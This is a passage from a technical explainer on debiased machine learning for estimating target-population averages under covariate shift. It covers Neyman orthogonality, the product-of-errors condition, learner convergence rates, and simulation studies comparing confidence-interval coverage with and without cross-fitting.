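The plug-in bias and the bias of reweighted outcomes are each proportional to the error in just one of the fitted functions. In the example, the plug-in bias is 0.05. The reweighted outcomes average 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 2.0 × 0.6 = 0.78, which gives a bias of 0.03. The table shows what happens when both fitted functions improve together.

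| Errors of both functions, relative to the example | Bias of plug-in | Bias of reweighted outcomes | Bias of corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| Halved | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.0025 |
| Cut to a tenth | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

Halving the errors halves the first two biases and quarters the third. Statisticians call this property of the corrected estimate Neyman orthogonality, after Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea for hypothesis tests in 1959. To state it formally, move both functions a fraction λ of the way from the truth to the fitted versions, so that the regression is μ + λ(f − μ) and the weight is w + λ(v − w). The corrected estimate then has expected value

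θ − λ² E_P[(v(X) − w(X))(f(X) − μ(X))].

Its derivative with respect to λ is zero at λ = 0, so a small error in either function has no first-order effect. The expected value of the plug-in is θ + λE_P[w(X)(f(X) − μ(X))], which has a non-zero slope. Ahrens and colleagues do the same check for treatment effects and find that the combination of an outcome model and weights is orthogonal, but weighting alone is not. They advise against using weighting alone with generic machine learners.

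Kato and colleagues aim to fit a regression for the target population under covariate shift by minimising a reweighted prediction error. With a kernel estimate of the shift weight, the weight error shrinks at a rate between n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/2), depending on the form of the true weight. The reweighted prediction error converges at the same rate, so with weighting alone its bias can be larger than the standard error. Adding a fitted outcome regression removes the first-order part of this bias. According to Lee and Ma, reweighting with estimated weights performs poorly unless the estimates converge almost as fast as a model with a few parameters would. For the doubly robust version, they prove a finite-sample bound under which the error of a parametric prediction model shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

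In the earlier example, estimated weights did better than known ones because separate group weights cancel chance imbalances. A penalised classifier with many covariates does not generally do this, so the example does not contradict the point above.

### Three parts of the error

Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues prove that the interval is valid by splitting the estimation error into pieces. Grouped by what makes each one small, there are three. The first is the error that would remain if the analyst knew both true functions:

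ideal error = (1/N) Σ μ(Z_i) + (1/n) Σ w(X_j)(Y_j − μ(X_j)) − θ.

The second is noise from using fitted functions:

fitting noise = (1/N) Σ [f(Z_i) − μ(Z_i)] − (1/n) Σ w(X_j)[f(X_j) − μ(X_j)] + (1/n) Σ [v(X_j) − w(X_j)][Y_j − μ(X_j)].

The third is the sample version of the bias:

product term = −(1/n) Σ [v(X_j) − w(X_j)][f(X_j) − μ(X_j)].

Adding the three and cancelling gives the corrected estimate minus θ exactly.

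On held-out data, the fitting noise averages to zero. Its first two sums cancel on average, as they did with known weights. Its last sum, which arises only with estimated weights, multiplies the weight error by outcome noise, which averages to zero at every x. The variance of the fitting noise is of order (‖f − μ‖² + ‖v − w‖²)/n, so the noise becomes negligible relative to the ideal error as long as f converges to μ and v converges to w, however slowly.

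This argument fails without cross-fitting. If the model interpolates its training data and is evaluated on those same points, then f(X_j) = Y_j, and the second sum in the fitting noise becomes −(1/n) Σ w(X_j)(Y_j − μ(X_j)). This exactly cancels the correction in the ideal error.

The table gives the typical size of each part in the two-group example, where the weights are 0.75 and 2.0 and the predictions are 0.9 and 0.7. The size is a standard deviation for the ideal error and the fitting noise, and a mean for the product term.

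| Part | n = 1,000, N = 10,000 | n = 10,000, N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal error | 0.0182 | 0.0057 |
| Fitting noise, with cross-fitting | 0.0048 | 0.0015 |
| Product term | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

More data shrinks the ideal error and the fitting noise even if the fitted functions do not improve, but the product term shrinks only if the functions improve. Cross-fitting has no effect on the product term, because a model that is wrong about group B is just as wrong on held-out people from group B.

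Linear regression with a lasso penalty can control the fitting noise without cross-fitting. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues prove that fitting both functions this way on the whole source sample gives a valid interval if the true functions are close to sparse, meaning that a few features capture most of each function, and if the penalties lie in a narrow range. They see the difficulty of hitting that range as an argument for cross-fitting in practice.

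### The theorem and its variance

The main theorem covers the cross-fitted estimate with any learners. Its conditions are:

- The observations in each sample are independent draws, the two samples are independent of each other, and N/n tends to a constant ξ.
- The true weight w(x) and the variance of Y at given covariates never exceed some fixed limits.
- In every fold, the fitted regression converges to μ and the fitted weight converges to w in mean square.
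- The product of the two root-mean-square errors shrinks faster than N^(−1/2).

Under these conditions, √N(θ̂ − θ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

V = Var_Q(μ(Z)) + ξ E_P[w(X)² Var(Y|X)],

so the standard error is √(V/N).

The last condition in the list, the product condition, makes the product term negligible. The convergence of each function does the same for the fitting noise, but this also requires the limit on the weights, because the fitting noise contains the model's error multiplied by w. A model can have a small average error over the source and still be badly wrong on a rare type of case, and an unbounded weight could magnify that error without limit. Because N/n tends to a constant, N^(−1/2) and n^(−1/2) are interchangeable in the product condition. In a real sample with N much larger than n, it is more useful to compare the product with the standard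 error itself, which the source sample mostly determines.

In the two-group example, ξ is 10, Var_Q(μ(Z)) is 0.0225 and E_P[w(X)² Var(Y|X)] is 0.328. V is therefore about 3.30, and the standard error at N = 10,000 is 0.0182, the same as if the analyst had known both functions.

Without further assumptions, no well-behaved estimator can have a lower variance in large samples. In *Towards the Efficient Inference by Incorporating Automated Computational Phenotypes under Covariate Shift*, Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculate this lower bound for a target population whose shift weight is unknown, and for a mean it equals V/N. They were motivated by a study of childhood diabetes in which experts reviewed selected patient charts and an algorithm assigned a diagnosis to everyone. They show that the algorithm's diagnoses can lower the bound only if they carry information beyond the recorded covariates.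 The gain comes entirely from patients whose charts no one reviewed, because a reviewed chart already supplies the true outcome.

To estimate V, replace each unknown with its fitted version:

V̂ = Var_i[f̄(Z_i)] + (N/n) × (1/n) Σ_j ṽ(X_j)² (Y_j − f̂(X_j))²,

where f̂ and ṽ are fitted without observation j, f̄ is the average of the K fitted models, and ṽ is the fitted weight after trimming. The factor N/n is essential. The July 2023 draft of the covariate-shift paper left it out, which is harmless when the two samples are the same size, and the later version includes it. In the two-group example, leaving it out would give a standard error of 0.0059 instead of 0.0182, and the interval's coverage would be about 48%.

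Trimming caps the fitted weights at a slowly growing τ to control the average of v̂(X)²(f̂(X) − μ(X))², which appears in the variance estimate. This average is not controlled just because v̂ and f̂ each converge in mean square, since a few cases could have both a very large fitted weight and a large model error. With the cap, the average is at most τ²‖f̂ − μ‖². The theorem therefore allows the cap to grow without limit, so that it eventually stops affecting the true weights, but slowly enough that τ‖f̂ − μ‖ goes to zero. If the regression error is of order n^(−0.3), for example, a cap of order n^0.2 grows slowly enough.

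### What the product condition means at a given sample size

Suppose the regression error is n^(−a), the weight error is n^(−b), and the standard error is n^(−1/2), ignoring constants. The product condition then requires a + b > 1/2. At n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.01. If both errors are n^(−0.3), each is 0.063 and their product is 0.004. The condition also holds if one error is n^(−0.4) and the other is n^(−0.15). The errors are then 0.025 and 0.251, so one is ten times the other, and their product is 0.006.

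The table adds two cases that fail. The coverage figures are worst cases, which assume that the bias equals the full product.

| Errors of the two functions | Product at n = 10,000 | Worst-case coverage, n = 10,000 | Worst-case coverage, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−0.3) and n^(−0.3) | 0.004 | 93% | 94% |
| n^(−0.4) and n^(−0.15) | 0.006 | 90% | 92% |
| n^(−0.25) and n^(−0.25) | 0.010 | 83% | 83% |
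| n^(−0.2) and n^(−0.2) | 0.025 | 29% | 2% |

The common rule of thumb that each function needs an error smaller than n^(−1/4) comes from the third row, which is the borderline when the two errors are equal. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, as the second row shows.

Meeting the condition guarantees 95% coverage only in the limit, and coverage can approach 95% very slowly. In the second row, the product is 0.63 standard errors at n = 10,000 and still 0.50 at n = 1,000,000. It would take 10^20 observations to reduce it to a tenth of a standard error. The constants also matter, because if each error were twice as large as the table assumes, every product would be four times as large. Showing that the exponents add up to a little over 1/2 is therefore not enough to show that the interval is reliable for the data at hand.

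Whether another estimator could tolerate larger errors in the two fitted functions depends on what the analyst is willing to assume, as Bonvini and colleagues (2024) note in *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*. If the analyst knows only how large those errors are, the corrected estimate already has the best possible rate. *It's Hard to Be Normal* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a treatment effect in a regression with a binary treatment. There, even an analyst who knew the exact distribution of the covariates could not improve on the product rate by more than a constant factor. Such knowledge would help more under covariate shift, because the covariate distributions of both populations determine the weights. Under smoothness assumptions, better estimators exist, and they are one option when the product condition fails.

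### Known weights, flexible learners and parametric models

The accuracy required of the outcome regression depends on where the weights come from. If the weights are known, the fitted regressions only have to converge to some fixed function, which need not be μ. If a flexible learner estimates the weights and the regression converges to the wrong function, the estimate's error includes a constant multiple of the weight error, and this term is usually much larger than the standard error.

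The two functions can also be fitted with parametric models, such as a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the weights. If both formulas are correct, each error is of order n^(−1/2). At n = 10,000 the product of the errors is about 0.0001, a hundredth of a standard error. If only one formula is correct, the product is of order n^(−1/2), the same size as the standard error. But the correct model's few estimated parameters are approximately normal around their true values, so the product behaves like extra noise centred on zero. The interval can still be valid if its standard error accounts for the estimated parameters. If both formulas are wrong, the estimate converges to the wrong value.

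| Setting | Outcome regression | Shift weight | Speed needed | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weights | Settles down to any fixed function | Exact | None | Estimate stays unbiased, but nothing guarantees coverage |
| Flexible learners for both | Converges to μ | Converges to w | Product of errors shrinks faster than the standard error | Bias as large as the standard error or larger |
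| Parametric, both formulas right | Error of order n^(−1/2) | Error of order n^(−1/2) | Met automatically | None |
| Parametric, one formula right | Right or wrong | Wrong or right | Met by the right formula | Usual standard error may be wrong |
| Parametric, both formulas wrong | Wrong limit | Wrong limit | No speed helps | Estimate converges to the wrong value |

Parametric models therefore need a correct formula, and flexible learners two small errors. Ahrens and colleagues used both approaches in the hospital study and suggest using each to check the other. Most estimates were similar, but they differed for one group of patients in the survey wave after admission. The parametric method estimated that a hospital stay raised out-of-pocket spending by $2,534, while cross-fitted random forests gave $937. Each estimate had a standard error of about $430. The true effect is unknown, but the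 two 95% intervals barely overlap.

### Whether common learners are accurate enough

The classical benchmark for nonparametric estimation, from Charles Stone's work in the early 1980s, is that no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−β/(2β+d)) for every function of d covariates with β derivatives. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024) describes how this rate implies the curse of dimensionality, in which each added covariate slows learning. Ignoring constants, with two derivatives and n = 10,000, the error is 0.046 for two covariates, 0.13 for five and 0.46 for twenty. If both functions have errors of this size, their product is 0.002 for two covariates, well under the standard error of 0.01, but 0.017 for five and 0.22 for twenty, both above it.

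The same rate applies to shift weights. *Transfer Learning with General Estimating Equations* (2024) proves that estimating a density ratio has the same best possible rate as estimating a single density, even though it requires two samples. The smaller sample limits accuracy, so adding millions of target covariates barely improves the weights when the source has only a thousand observations.

For each error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), β must exceed d/2, as *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) works out for density ratios. With twenty covariates, this means more than ten derivatives. The product condition is more flexible. If the regression has β₁ derivatives and the weight has β₂, then

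β₁/(2β₁ + d) + β₂/(2β₂ + d) > 1/2 exactly when √(β₁β₂) > d/2.

A very smooth weight can therefore make up for a rough regression, and vice versa. With ten covariates, two derivatives are enough for either function if the other has more than 12.5.

Faster rates require the function to have some simpler structure that the learner can exploit:

- **Few relevant covariates.** The lasso's error is of order √(s log p/n) if s of p candidate features matter. With s = 10, p = 1,000 and n = 10,000, that is 0.083. If both functions are this sparse, the product is 0.007, against a standard error of 0.01.
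- **Data of low effective dimension.** If the covariates lie close to a surface of d* dimensions, a suitable neural network can learn the shift weight almost as if there were only d* covariates. With two derivatives, twenty covariates and d* = 3, the benchmark error falls from 0.46 to 0.07.
- **A correct parametric form for the weight.** A least-squares fit then has an error of order n^(−1/2). The form has to be right for the ratio, and the two densities can be as complicated as they like.

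*Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Smooth Functionals of Nonparametric M-Estimands* (2025) lists other learners that can converge faster than n^(−1/4) under certain conditions, including additive models, kernel methods, gradient-boosted trees and neural networks. These conditions are demanding and apply to particular versions of each learner. *A Debiased Machine Learning Single-Imputation Framework for Item Nonresponse in Surveys* (2026) stresses that no single rate covers arbitrary forests, boosted trees, neural networks or ensembles, because the rate depends on the true function, the covariates and the tuning. *Debiased Machine Learning* (2026) describes the rates of classical regression methods as well understood and those of modern learners as less settled.

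The proofs often do not apply to software with default settings. Ahrens and colleagues cite results that random forests with near-default tuning may converge too slowly in high dimensions, and that deep regression trees may fail to converge at some points. They add that no known method reaches the n^(−1/4) rate for a high-dimensional function with no simplifying structure. An analyst with fifty covariates is therefore assuming that the outcome and the shift each depend on those covariates in some fairly simple way, and that the chosen learner can learn these relationships. These assumptions are often plausible, but neither the theorem nor cross-fitting provides evidence for them.

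### What out-of-fold losses can show

Cross-fitting yields a prediction error for each source observation from a model that never saw it, and these errors seem to be the natural evidence about accuracy. But the average squared prediction error mixes two things:

E_P[(Y − f(X))²] = E_P[Var(Y|X)] + ‖f − μ‖².

The outcome model's squared prediction error is the sum of the outcome noise and the model's squared distance from the true regression μ. Only the distance from μ matters for the product condition, and the analyst does not know how large the noise is. In the two-group example, the model's squared error is 0.122, of which 0.120 is noise that no model can predict. Its R² is 0.09, and the true regression would reach only 0.11. A model with an R² of 0.9 could be further from μ, relative to the noise, than this one.

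The same problem affects the weights. The least-squares criterion L(v) equals ‖v − w‖² − E_P[w(X)²], and the last term is unknown. The weights of 0.75 and 2.0 have L = −1.5. The true weights have L = −1.5625, but an analyst who sees −1.5 cannot tell that the minimum is so close.

Differences in loss between learners are more informative, because the unknown terms cancel. If one weight function has a loss 0.45 higher than another, its squared weight error is at least 0.45, since the other's cannot be negative. The difference does not show how accurate the better weight function is.

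In the minimum-wage study, the logistic regression weights for 2004 had a loss 0.45 higher than the direct lasso weights, so the logistic weights had a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.67. For the outcome model, the out-of-sample prediction error was 0.163 for linear regression, 0.165 for a random forest, and 0.163 for a model with no covariates. These errors do not show whether the covariates barely predict the change in teen employment or the learners failed to find the relationship.

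By the same comparison, the forest's regression error is roughly 0.026 or more and the forest-based weight error is 0.70 or more. The upper limit on the bias of that pair is then at least 0.018, about one standard error. These figures are rough because the published errors are rounded and have sampling error. The actual bias may be smaller, and the forest estimate of −0.023 was almost the same as the lasso's −0.024. But the product condition alone does not ensure that the forest interval is valid.

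Small samples make even comparisons between models unreliable. In the two-group example with 1,000 labels, the true regression's average squared error is 0.002 lower than the flawed model's, and the standard error of that difference is 0.0014. Cross-validation would often fail to show that the true regression is clearly better, even though using the flawed model with weights of 0.75 and 2.0 lowers the interval's coverage by five percentage points.

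Losses are most useful for ruling out learners that have plainly failed. In the MTurk study, Ahrens and colleagues used twelve learners to estimate the coefficient on pay in a regression with flexible controls, which also has a product-form bias. The estimates ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Three versions of boosted trees had an out-of-fold R² of about 0.85 for the time taken to fill a job and 0.74 for pay, and gave estimates between −0.061 and −0.040. Three neural networks had an R² below 0.04 for the time taken, and their estimates were −3.9, −0.01 and 2.1. The −0.01 estimate had a standard error of 1.9, so it was probably close to the boosted-tree estimates by luck. The losses separated the learners well, but they could not establish that the boosted trees' remaining errors were small enough for a 95% interval.

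Such checks can sometimes show that the justification for an interval has failed, but never that it holds. *On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2019) presents tests that can reject the claim that the bias is small next to the standard error, and that give an upper bound on the interval's true coverage. The tests need no assumption about how smooth or sparse the two functions are, but without such assumptions no test is certain to detect a large bias, however much data there is. *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators* (2023), by the same researchers, tests the product condition itself, and the same limit applies. They also point out that rejecting the product condition does not prove that the interval is wrong, because errors in different parts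 of the population can cancel, as they did for the model that overpredicts by 0.1 in both groups.

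## Coverage measured with and without cross-fitting

Theory explains why cross-fitting keeps the fitting noise small, but not how much coverage an analyst loses without it. Simulations can measure that loss because the researcher knows the true value and can compute intervals from the same data both ways. Most of these simulations estimate treatment effects, and estimating them is a covariate shift problem.

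### A treatment effect as two covariate shifts

Suppose a population is half group A and half group B, and 40% of group A and 10% of group B receive a treatment. A quarter of the population is treated, and the treated are 80% A and 20% B. An analyst wants to estimate the average outcome if everyone were treated, but observes outcomes under treatment only for the treated, so the treated are the source and the whole population is the target. The shift weight is the overall treatment rate divided by the probability of treatment given the covariates, which is 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 for group A and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 for group B, as in the running example.

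The untreated people form another source, 40% A and 60% B, with weights of 1.25 for A and 0.83 for B. The average treatment effect is the difference between the two target averages. The covariate-shift condition becomes the assumption that, among people with the same covariates, treatment is as good as random. The only structural difference from the New York and Raleigh problem is that every treated person also belongs to the target.

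### Random forests and retirement savings

Ahrens and colleagues based a simulation on 9,915 household records from a study of how eligibility for a 401(k), an American workplace pension plan, affects net financial assets. They fitted random forests to the real records, treated the fitted functions as the truth, and drew new eligibility and asset values for the same households 10,000 times. The true average effect was about $6,889. All estimates used forests with the same settings, and the cross-fitted versions used ten folds.

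| Estimate | Cross-fitted | Bias ($) | Standard deviation ($) | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | Yes | 47 | 627 | 94.5% |
| Corrected | No | 142 | 619 | 91.1% |
| Plug-in | Yes | 595 | 606 | 83.4% |
| Plug-in | No | 644 | 605 | 81.5% |
| Reweighted outcomes | Yes | 756 | 842 | 85.1% |
| Reweighted outcomes | No | 747 | 837 | 85.3% |

The correction affected coverage more than cross-fitting did. Cross-fitting changed the coverage of the two uncorrected estimates by less than two percentage points, because it does not reduce regularisation bias. The plug-in's bias is about one standard deviation, for which the coverage formula gives 83%. The researchers also helped the uncorrected intervals by building them from the true spread of the estimates across replications, which an analyst would not know.

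For the corrected estimate, omitting cross-fitting lowered coverage by 3.4 percentage points, far more than the simulation error of about 0.3. Bias accounted for only about half a point of this, since it was $142, or 0.23 standard deviations. When the researchers used the true spread in place of the estimated standard error, coverage without cross-fitting was 94.5%. The estimated standard errors were therefore too small, by roughly a tenth judging from the coverage.

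Partial overfitting shrinks the correction and the residuals' part of the standard error by the same share, but the narrower interval affects coverage more than the shifted centre does. Here the correction was about one standard error, so shrinking it by a tenth would move the estimate by a tenth of a standard error, which hardly affects coverage. Shrinking the residuals' part by a tenth would make the interval about a tenth too narrow.

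This was a mild test because the researchers limited tree depth to eight levels for the outcome and four for eligibility, so a tree could not isolate single households among nearly 10,000. The true model was also a random forest, which should suit a forest learner.

### Two hundred instruments

In the other simulation by Ahrens and colleagues, which involves instrumental variables, coverage without cross-fitting was zero. Instrumental variables affect the outcome only through the treatment. An analyst predicts the treatment from the instruments and relates the outcome to the prediction, which removes the part of the treatment that shares unobserved causes with the outcome.

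Each data set had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, of which six had any influence. The true effect was zero, and an ordinary regression of outcome on treatment was off by about 0.5. The table shows results from 1,000 repetitions. Methods with cross-fitting used five folds.

| Prediction of the treatment | Cross-fitted | Bias | Standard deviation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function known | Not needed | −0.008 | 0.077 | 95.7% |
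| Linear regression on all 200 instruments | No | 0.323 | 0.045 | 0% |
| Linear regression on all 200 instruments | Yes | −0.033 | 0.173 | 93.8% |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.374 | 0.037 | 0% |
| Boosted trees | Yes | −0.020 | 0.108 | 95.9% |

The linear regression failed even though it is the simplest learner in the table. With 200 coefficients and 1,000 observations, each observation's own treatment value gets an average weight of 20% in its prediction, so the prediction contains some of the variation that the instruments were supposed to remove. Linear regression is safe only when it has few coefficients relative to the number of observations. Boosted trees failed too, although they used a validation sample to decide when to stop training.

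The design with zero coverage has no shift weight or correction, and the unobserved causes of treatment and outcome have a correlation of 0.6. Overfitting therefore affects the estimate directly. In a corrected estimate, overfitting removes only part of the correction, so zero coverage is not a realistic forecast for a corrected target average.

### Volunteer surveys

Seaman, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased machine learning for combining probability and nonprobability survey data*, compared coverage with and without cross-fitting, using separate source and target samples. The source is a volunteer survey that records covariates and outcomes, and the target sample is a probability survey that supplies covariates. Each person's weight is the inverse of their probability of volunteering, which the analyst has to estimate.

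They simulated a population of about 600,000 people in 1,000 clusters, with four covariates. The expected number of volunteers was 500, 1,000 or 5,000, and the probability survey had between 250 and 3,000 people. In half of the 48 scenarios, regression formulas with only main effects were correct for both functions. In the other half, both functions also contained an interaction and a squared term. The outcome was continuous in 24 scenarios and binary in the rest. For each scenario, they generated 400 data sets and applied two flexible learners, XGBoost (boosted trees) and the highly adaptive lasso (a penalised regression on a very large set of step functions).

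With a continuous outcome and the more complicated functions, intervals from the simple formulas had coverage as low as 10%. Intervals from the two flexible learners with five-fold cross-fitting stayed near 95% and never fell below 90%. However, in two scenarios where the simple formulas were correct, some cross-fitted XGBoost intervals had 88% coverage.

Turning cross-fitting off hardly changed the true spread of the estimates, but it lowered the coverage of the XGBoost intervals in many scenarios, mainly because the estimated standard errors shrank. The bias also rose slightly. With the highly adaptive lasso, turning cross-fitting off slightly reduced the bias for continuous outcomes, and coverage depended less on cross-fitting. For binary outcomes, the paper's main text and appendix give different directions for the change in bias, but both report better coverage with cross-fitting in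 most scenarios.

Coverage fell most for estimates normalised by the estimated population size, which had about half the standard error of the unnormalised ones. The fall was probably larger because normalising removes the chance variation in the total survey weight, which overfitting does not affect, so the residuals make up more of the remaining variance. With 400 data sets, the observed coverage of a correct interval can differ from 95% by about two points, so the pattern across scenarios is more reliable than any single result.

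### Raising the complexity of the learner

In *Cross-Fitted Survey-Weighted TMLE with Design-Based Variance for Causal Machine Learning*, Karim (2026) repeated one analysis with increasingly complex learners to test how complex a learner has to be before ordinary fitting fails. The target was the effect of a treatment on the rate of a yes-or-no outcome in a population of about 120,000, with a true effect of about 0.21. The simulated surveys sampled clusters of people and over-represented some kinds of people, with known survey weights. One survey design had 1,518 people, and the other, which resembled the main American health examination survey, NHANES, had 2,034. Karim drew 1,000 samples under each design.

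The learners ranged from a generalised linear model to a random forest grown until it reproduced its training data. Without cross-fitting, when the learners were fitted on the full sample, coverage was close to 95% with the two simplest sets of learners. It slipped with the third set and fell to between 18% and 22% with the interpolating forest, where the estimates were badly biased and their standard errors were far below the true spread. Cross-fitted intervals had coverage close to 95% throughout, though they were somewhat too wide with the interpolating forest.

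An interpolating forest is an unusual choice, so Karim also tried three more typical ensembles, each a weighted combination of different learners. Full-sample fitting gave 89% to 91% coverage, and cross-fitting gave 93% to 95%. An analyst who used a typical ensemble without cross-fitting would therefore lose about four points of coverage, similar to the loss in the retirement-savings simulation.

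Using cross-validation to choose an ensemble's weights, as many analysts already do, does not replace cross-fitting. Karim tested this with folds that kept clusters whole and found coverage of 85% to 88% for the same ensembles. After cross-validation, the software refits the ensemble to all the data, so each person's prediction still comes from a model trained on that person's outcome.

The interpolating forest also memorised the treatment assignments, with fitted treatment probabilities reaching 0 and 1. The cross-fitted procedure applied a floor of 0.05 to its probabilities, so the difference between 20% and 95% coverage with this forest is not due to cross-fitting alone. The cross-fitted version also left the survey weights out of the fitting step, but Karim found that internal cross-validation without those weights undercovered too.

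Karim repeated the exercise on four real questions in NHANES, such as whether short sleep is associated with obesity. As the forests grew deeper, the full-sample estimates became inflated and sometimes changed sign, while the cross-fitted ones stayed stable. These results support the claim about instability, but they give no evidence about coverage because the true effects are unknown.

### When ordinary fitting is enough

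Fitting on the full sample is still valid if the fitted model depends only weakly on the observations used in the correction. Researchers have two main ways to prove that this dependence is weak.

One way to control the fitting noise without cross-fitting is to limit the complexity of the functions the learner can return. Suppose it picks one of M candidates, and each candidate's average error over the sample differs from its expected value by chance. The largest of these M differences is at most about √(2 log M) times a typical one. This factor is 3.7 for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million. The fitting noise can be that many times larger than with cross-fitting, but it still becomes negligible if the fitted functions converge to the truth.

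An interpolating learner has no such limit. With yes-or-no outcomes, it must be able to return a different function for each of the 2^n possible patterns of n outcomes. The factor is then √(2n log 2), which grows as fast as √n and so cancels the usual shrinking of noise with sample size. Statisticians call a class of functions Donsker if it is small enough for the argument to work without a finite list. Generalised linear models with a fixed number of coefficients belong to such classes, and deep forests generally do not. Karim points out that adding smooth learners to an ensemble, however many, never takes it outside a Donsker class, but adding a single interpolating forest can.

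The other approach is to show that the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training observation barely changes the prediction for that observation. If the algorithm averages the 100 nearest training cases, including the case itself, each case has a 1% share in its own prediction, compared with 100% if it uses only the nearest case. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues prove that intervals with known weights are valid without cross-fitting if the analyst can control either the complexity of the class or the stability of the algorithm.

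The lasso is the best-understood example. The earlier result for covariate shift allows it to be fitted on the full sample if the true functions are nearly sparse and the penalties lie in a narrow range. Ahrens and colleagues note that such results exist for relatively few learners. They also cite simulations in which cross-fitted flexible learners did about as well as these specialised methods when the methods' conditions held, and better when those conditions failed.

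### Clustered data and pretrained models

Two papers from 2026 study cases where splitting removes an especially large share of the training data or seems unnecessary. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (Chen and Chiang, 2026) considers data with several kinds of clusters, such as sales by firm and market, where two observations can be related because they share a firm or a market. To keep a held-out block independent of its training data, the analyst has to discard every observation that shares a firm or market with the block. With five groups of firms and five groups of markets, each model trains on (4/5)² = 64% of the data. With two groups of each, it trains on only a quarter.

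Chen and Chiang use a method called localisation to prove that an analyst can fit on the full sample instead of cross-fitting. They consider only functions in a small region around the truth, which shrinks as the sample grows and contains the fitted function with probability approaching one. Complexity then has to be limited only within that region. They argue that, apart from some special cases, little general theory shows that cross-fitting improves estimates, even for independent data. That is a fair point about efficiency, but their theorem still requires the functions near the truth to be limited in complexity, so it does not cover a forest that interpolates.

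Pretrained tabular models can also overfit, even though they are not trained on the analyst's data. TabPFN, for example, is a neural network trained in advance on millions of synthetic data sets. An analyst gives it labelled rows as context, and it predicts the outcomes of other rows in a single pass without changing its weights. If a row appears both in the context and among the rows to predict, the model can copy its label.

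In *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of confidence intervals for treatment effects with and without cross-fitting. They used four covariates, samples of 200, 1,200 and 5,000 people, and 200 simulated data sets for each setting. In some settings, TabPFN and a similar pretrained model had close to 95% coverage without cross-fitting. But with 200 people and simple true functions, TabPFN's coverage without cross-fitting was 66%, compared with 87% to 88% for ensembles that included simple regressions. With cross-fitting, the pretrained models averaged 95% to 96% coverage over the three sample sizes.

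The researchers also simulated 2,200 data sets, each with about 80 covariate columns and 1,000 people, from the records of mothers and children in a long-running American pregnancy study. Without cross-fitting, confidence intervals built with pretrained models and other flexible learners had poor coverage. The fitted treatment probabilities were consistent with the pretrained models memorising who was treated. An analyst with a small sample or many covariates should therefore cross-fit these models like any other flexible learner. For a pretrained model, this means leaving the held-out rows out of the context.

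Cross-fitting did not make up for learners that approximated the true functions badly. When the simulation gave the learners only distorted versions of the covariates, a flexible ensemble of forests, boosted trees and additive models averaged 66% coverage with cross-fitting. Simple regressions and ensembles built around them had lower coverage, between 25% and 50%. The pretrained models reached 90% to 91%.

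### What cross-fitting costs

Cross-fitting with K folds trains each model on only a share (K − 1)/K of the data. If the regression error shrinks like n^(−a) and the weight error like n^(−b), this multiplies the product of the two errors by (K/(K − 1))^(a+b). Suppose a + b = 0.6 and the bias with full-sample training is 0.4 standard errors, which gives 93% coverage before counting any overfitting. The table shows how splitting alone changes this bias.

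| Folds | Share of data used for training | Bias in standard errors | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.61 | 90.6% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.46 | 92.6% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.43 | 92.9% |

With five or ten folds, the loss is small compared with the three to four points that cross-fitting gained for forests and ensembles, but with two folds it can cancel much of that gain. In the retirement-savings simulation, cross-fitting with ten folds increased the standard deviation of the corrected estimate by only 1.3%.

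Cross-fitting has little benefit for a simple model with the correct form. If the outcome model is a rate for each group in a sample of 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, a person's own outcome contributes 1/800 or 1/200 of their prediction. Removing so small a dependence cannot noticeably improve coverage. Karim's cross-fitted interval for the generalised linear model had coverage slightly below 95% in one of the two designs, which he attributes to splitting a small sample.

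The more obvious drawback of cross-fitting is the extra computation. Fitting two functions once takes two rounds of training, while fitting them with five folds over five random splits takes fifty. The extra training is trivial for a linear model, but it may make the analysis infeasible for a large language model adapted to the analyst's text. Repeating the random split is useful because the estimate depends on it, as it did in the hospital study.

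### From one sample to two

Only one of these experiments, by Seaman and colleagues, has separate source and target samples, so there is little evidence here about covariate shift in its usual form. The others show how a learner behaves when it is trained on the data used to evaluate it, but the calculations differ when the samples are separate.

The target here is the average outcome if everyone were treated. Let r be the difference between a treated person's outcome and the prediction from a model trained without that person, and let π be the person's treatment probability. With cross-fitting, the person contributes the prediction plus r/π. Without it, the model also trains on the person's own outcome. If this closes a share h of the gap, the prediction rises by hr and the weighted residual falls by hr/π. The person's contribution therefore changes by −hr(1/π − 1), which removes a share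 h(1 − π) of the correction r/π. The rise in the prediction offsets part of the loss because the person also belongs to the target population.

With separate samples, the source person's prediction appears only in the residual, so the correction loses the full share h. In the example at the start of this section, a share of 0.3 would remove 18% of the correction for group A and 27% for group B in the treatment-effect problem, compared with 30% for both groups with separate samples.

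Memorised weights are also more harmful under covariate shift than in treatment effect estimation. If a classifier memorises who was treated, the treated people's fitted probabilities approach 1, so their weights 1/π fall toward 1 and some of the correction remains. Under covariate shift, a classifier can memorise which units came from the source sample. Their fitted odds of coming from the target then approach zero, as do their weights, so the correction vanishes and the estimate returns to the plug-in.

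For a given learner and source sample, omitting cross-fitting should therefore reduce coverage at least as much under covariate shift as in the treatment-effect experiments. Seaman and colleagues found a moderate loss of coverage with XGBoost, but they had only four covariates. The arithmetic implies that the loss is largest with separate samples, many covariates and a learner close to interpolating, and no experiment described here combines all three.

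## When one fitted function is slow to converge or wrong

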